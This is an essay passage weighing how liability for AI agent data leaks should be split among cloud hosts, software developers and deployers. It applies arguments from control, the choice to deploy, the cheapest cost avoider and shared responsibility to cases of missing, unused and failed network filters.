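*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules and reaches a similar view through criminology. Research on crime prevention assigns duties by position, regardless of intention. One party can restrain the offender, another can protect the target, and a "place manager" controls the setting. A bar owner can refuse to serve a violent customer even if the owner did not cause the violence. A host is in a similar position, and Lemieux and Abouzeid list rules on outgoing connections among the controls that hosts hold. They assign no duty to the AI system, because the system controls none of the conditions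 that produced its conduct.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform operator who lets agents interact without restriction has made a safety decision, and that courts should judge that decision as they would a developer's decision to omit content filters. If the same reasoning applies to network filters, the host in the missing-filter case can't defend itself by saying that it did nothing.

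However, being able to prevent a harm doesn't always create a duty to do so. The host could also read all its customers' traffic and block anything suspicious, but few customers would want that. The developer had some control too, since it decided which data to put on the host's machine. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that a victim who could have blocked an attack did not necessarily have a duty to, and say it depends on proportionality, resources and whether there was a separate legal or contractual obligation. They give platforms a shared duty to prevent harm, but only for some types of incident.

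A defender of the argument can narrow its premise so that control creates a duty only when the harm is foreseeable and preventing it is not too burdensome. Hosts that sell to agent developers can foresee leaks, and several already offer destination lists, so the burden is probably manageable. This reply works for a network filter, but it makes the host's duty depend on the burden of prevention as well as on control.

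### Responsibility follows the choice to deploy

On another view, anyone who starts a risky activity for their own benefit should be responsible for the harm it does to outsiders. The software firm chose the host, and the deployer chose to let an agent handle its suppliers' bills. They could not have built the host's filter, but they could have declined to run the agent without one. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner rule rests on similar reasoning.

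*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, gives two legal arguments for making deployers pay for an AI system's share of the blame. If the system resembles an employee, the deployer is liable for the system's entire share, as an employer would be. If it resembles a product, the deployer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public, as a California judge argued about manufacturers in 1944. But a large host can spread a loss across far more customers than a small software firm can, so the insurance argument may favour holding the host liable.

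The most serious objection is Elish's (2019) argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Even so, less than two weeks later a newspaper ran a headline blaming "human error".

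Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that the law could misplace liability for AI in the same way. A software firm that followed every instruction might take the blame for a host's filter merely because its name is on the product.

Supporters of the argument from choice can reply that Elish's operators worked with equipment other people had chosen, while the software firm chose its host and earns money from the agent. Her concept fits the deployer's clerk better. A clerk who approves a forged payment because the agent's screen showed a real supplier's name has little information and no say over the host. A deployer that disciplined the clerk would repeat the mistake Elish describes.

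### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists ask which rule would minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Courts often lack the information to make this comparison. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, propose that a court decide only which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, bears the loss whether or not it was careless, which gives it a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

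An invented example shows why this party is often the host. Suppose 1,000 firms use a host, and each has a 1% chance this year of a leak that costs €100,000. The expected loss is €1,000 per firm, or €1 million altogether. The host could spend €200,000 on a filter that prevents all the leaks, while each firm would have to spend €3,000 on its own proxy. If the firms bear the losses, none will build a proxy, because it costs more than it saves. If the host bears the losses, it will build the filter, which saves €800,000 overall. The firms could jointly pay the host to build it, but organising 1,000 customers is difficult.

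Who should be responsible can depend on the precaution. Only the software firm knows that its agent handles bank details, so it can most easily keep unnecessary details off the host's machine. Calabresi and Hirschoff make a similar distinction for lawnmowers. A manufacturer can expect people to mow near stones even if the manual forbids it, but someone who drives a mower on the pavement can judge that risk better than the manufacturer.

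*Least Cost Avoidance* (Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) shows how the rule can fail when either party could prevent the accident. In the standard model, society's total cost is *l*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are what the two parties spend on care and *l* is the expected loss from accidents. The paper studies cases where only one party should spend anything. If neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will hold liable. Any precaution also reduces the other party's expected liability, so both are tempted to spend too little. The developer may skip the proxy because it expects a court to blame the host, while the host expects the developer to be blamed.

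Garoupa and Dari-Mattiacci find that regulation avoids this problem, because a regulator can fine a party for skipping a required precaution even if no accident follows. If a rule required every host to offer a destination list, nobody would have to guess who should provide one. They caution that their finding assumes an ideal regulator, free from pressure by the companies it regulates. Their objection is also weak where only one party can act, as when a host's kernel needs a patch.

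### Many hands and shared responsibility

One argument for sharing responsibility is that several parties usually contribute to a failure. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied an older idea, the "problem of many hands", to computing. When many people help to build a system, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for what it does. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed switch, and fewer safety features than earlier versions had.

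Cloud services have spread these contributions across separate companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that each company keeps control of its own component and can usually identify only the companies one or two steps away along the supply chain. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". The invoice agent's deployer may not know which host its software firm uses, and the host may not know that the agent handles bank details.

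One argument is that if no company has control or knowledge of the whole system, none should be responsible for all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own obligations. Cobbe and colleagues add that some suppliers have no meaningful effect on the outcome, so not everyone in the supply chain needs to share responsibility.

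Sharing liability can leave the injured supplier worse off, since it would have to identify each contributor and prove that contributor's share from outside the chain. Each company might also spend less on prevention if it expected the others to pay part of any loss. In its review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that the many-hands problem, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to a harm, has already led to calls for strict liability or for making whole enterprises liable.

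The supplier could claim full compensation from one company, which would then recover shares from the others. The EU's product liability rules allow this for some harms. Companies can also make one party responsible for each precaution, as CoSAI recommends. But they still need a reason to choose the host or the developer, and that reason would have to be based on control, choice or cost.

### Testing the positions on the three cases

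The table shows who would be mainly responsible under each position.

| Position | Missing filter, disclosed | Unused filter | Failed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Host, if a filter is affordable and the leak foreseeable | Developer for the setting, host for the default | Host |
| Choice to deploy | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer towards the supplier, host towards its customer |
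| Cheapest cost avoider | Developer if it could act on the warning, otherwise host | Host if many customers overlook the setting, otherwise developer | Host, unless a simple test would have revealed the failure |
| Shared | Developer and host, with a larger share for whichever could more easily have prevented the leak | Developer and host | Mostly host |

In the missing-filter case, a software firm that read the warning could have kept the bank details off the host's machine or run the extraction code somewhere else. If it went ahead anyway, it seems right for the firm to bear most of the responsibility. This judgement depends on the warning being specific, because a developer could not learn from "Customers are responsible for network security" that the host has no filter.

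In the unused-filter case, the developer could have changed one setting, but Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that a careless user may still not be the cheapest cost avoider. They give the example of an employer who knows that workers sometimes misuse a machine and can buy one that is harder to misuse. The host can count how many customers leave the filter off, though it can't tell which of them meant to. It could require every developer to choose between open and limited access when creating an agent, and anyone who then chose open access would have little excuse. Without such a prompt, the developer still seems mainly responsible, because anyone deploying an agent that handles bank details should check its network settings. The host deserves some of the blame if it knew that many customers were overlooking the filter.

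The failed-filter case resembles the Therac-25 more than Three Mile Island. The Therac-25's display indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, and Elish notes that technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The press blamed the computer. A developer whose settings page shows an active filter is in much the same position, unless a harmless connection test would have exposed the failure. For example, an ordinary test would not have exposed the flaw that AIR found in Vercel's filter. The host should bear most of the responsibility for a failure like that. The supplier still has good reason to expect compensation from the deployer first, because the deployer brought the supplier's bank details into the system.

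### Can the developer choose another host?

Defenders of hosts can say that a developer who dislikes a platform's controls is free to use another. This argument matters most in the missing-filter case, where the developer knew about the gap. Calabresi and Hirschoff's discussion of product warnings helps to test it, using the example of a product that occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. A warning lets people make a sensible choice only if they can tell whether they are at risk and a close substitute exists. It would probably shift the loss to the user if the product were a cosmetic with many substitutes, but it would not if the product were the only medicine that could save the user's life.

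The developer therefore has to know about the missing control before committing to a host. In the failed-filter case, comparing hosts would not have helped, because the host's documentation described a working filter. A developer may also be unable to discover a weakness beyond the accountability horizon, in a company that its host relies on.

An alternative is not a realistic choice if it costs far more than the expected loss. If moving the agent would cost €20,000 and the expected loss is €1,000 a year, few firms would move. But Calabresi and Hirschoff also count not using a product as an alternative, and the deployer could go back to having a clerk enter the payments. This makes the reply stronger for an invoice agent than for a service that a hospital cannot do without.

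Dependence on one supplier is harder to judge. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a customer usually needs a large cloud provider much more than the provider needs the customer. Providers offer small customers standard take-it-or-leave-it contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw services. They may also bundle services in ways that make one component hard to replace. A smaller host may rent its machines from the same large provider, so changing hosts may not remove the weakness. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which companies in AI depend on which others, so it is difficult to say how common this is.

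The reply is fairly strong today for limits on network destinations, at least for a new project. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Vercel all let developers limit where an agent can connect, so a developer who starts on a host without a filter has chosen it over several close substitutes. The reply is weaker for a firm that has spent years building on one platform, and weaker still if the host removed the control after the firm started using the platform. It also does not answer the supplier, who chose neither the agent nor the host.

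### Duties that most positions support

All four positions support requiring hosts to disclose missing controls clearly before a developer commits to the platform. The host has this information and can publish it easily, and the developer can't make an informed choice without it. For similar reasons, a host should state its default settings, repair any control that fails and promptly tell customers about the failure, and avoid displaying settings that have no effect.

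The developer should turn on the available controls, test them, and keep off the platform any data it cannot protect there. It should also tell the deployer about the remaining gaps, because the deployer may not know who the host is. The deployer should limit the agent's authority to account for those gaps, and give anyone who approves payments enough information to refuse one. Each company should also keep records. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of AI agents, argues that liability rules should make responsibility traceable after a failure, and it holds an agent's provider responsible for failing to maintain required logs.

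The arguments still differ on whether a clear warning is enough. A host that discloses a missing filter has met its responsibility under the argument from choice, but may still have to build the filter under the argument from control. It may also have to build one under the cost argument if customers have no good substitute. A reasonable compromise would require hosts to supply inexpensive controls that many agents need, such as a destination list, and only to disclose which others are missing. Someone would have to decide which controls hosts must supply and update the requirement as agents change.

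The cost argument and the argument from choice also lead to different answers when a filter fails even though the host tested it thoroughly and the developer checked it. Nobody was careless, so fault can't determine who bears the loss. The cost argument probably places the loss on the host, which can best judge whether more testing would be worthwhile. The argument from choice would place it on the companies that deployed the agent.
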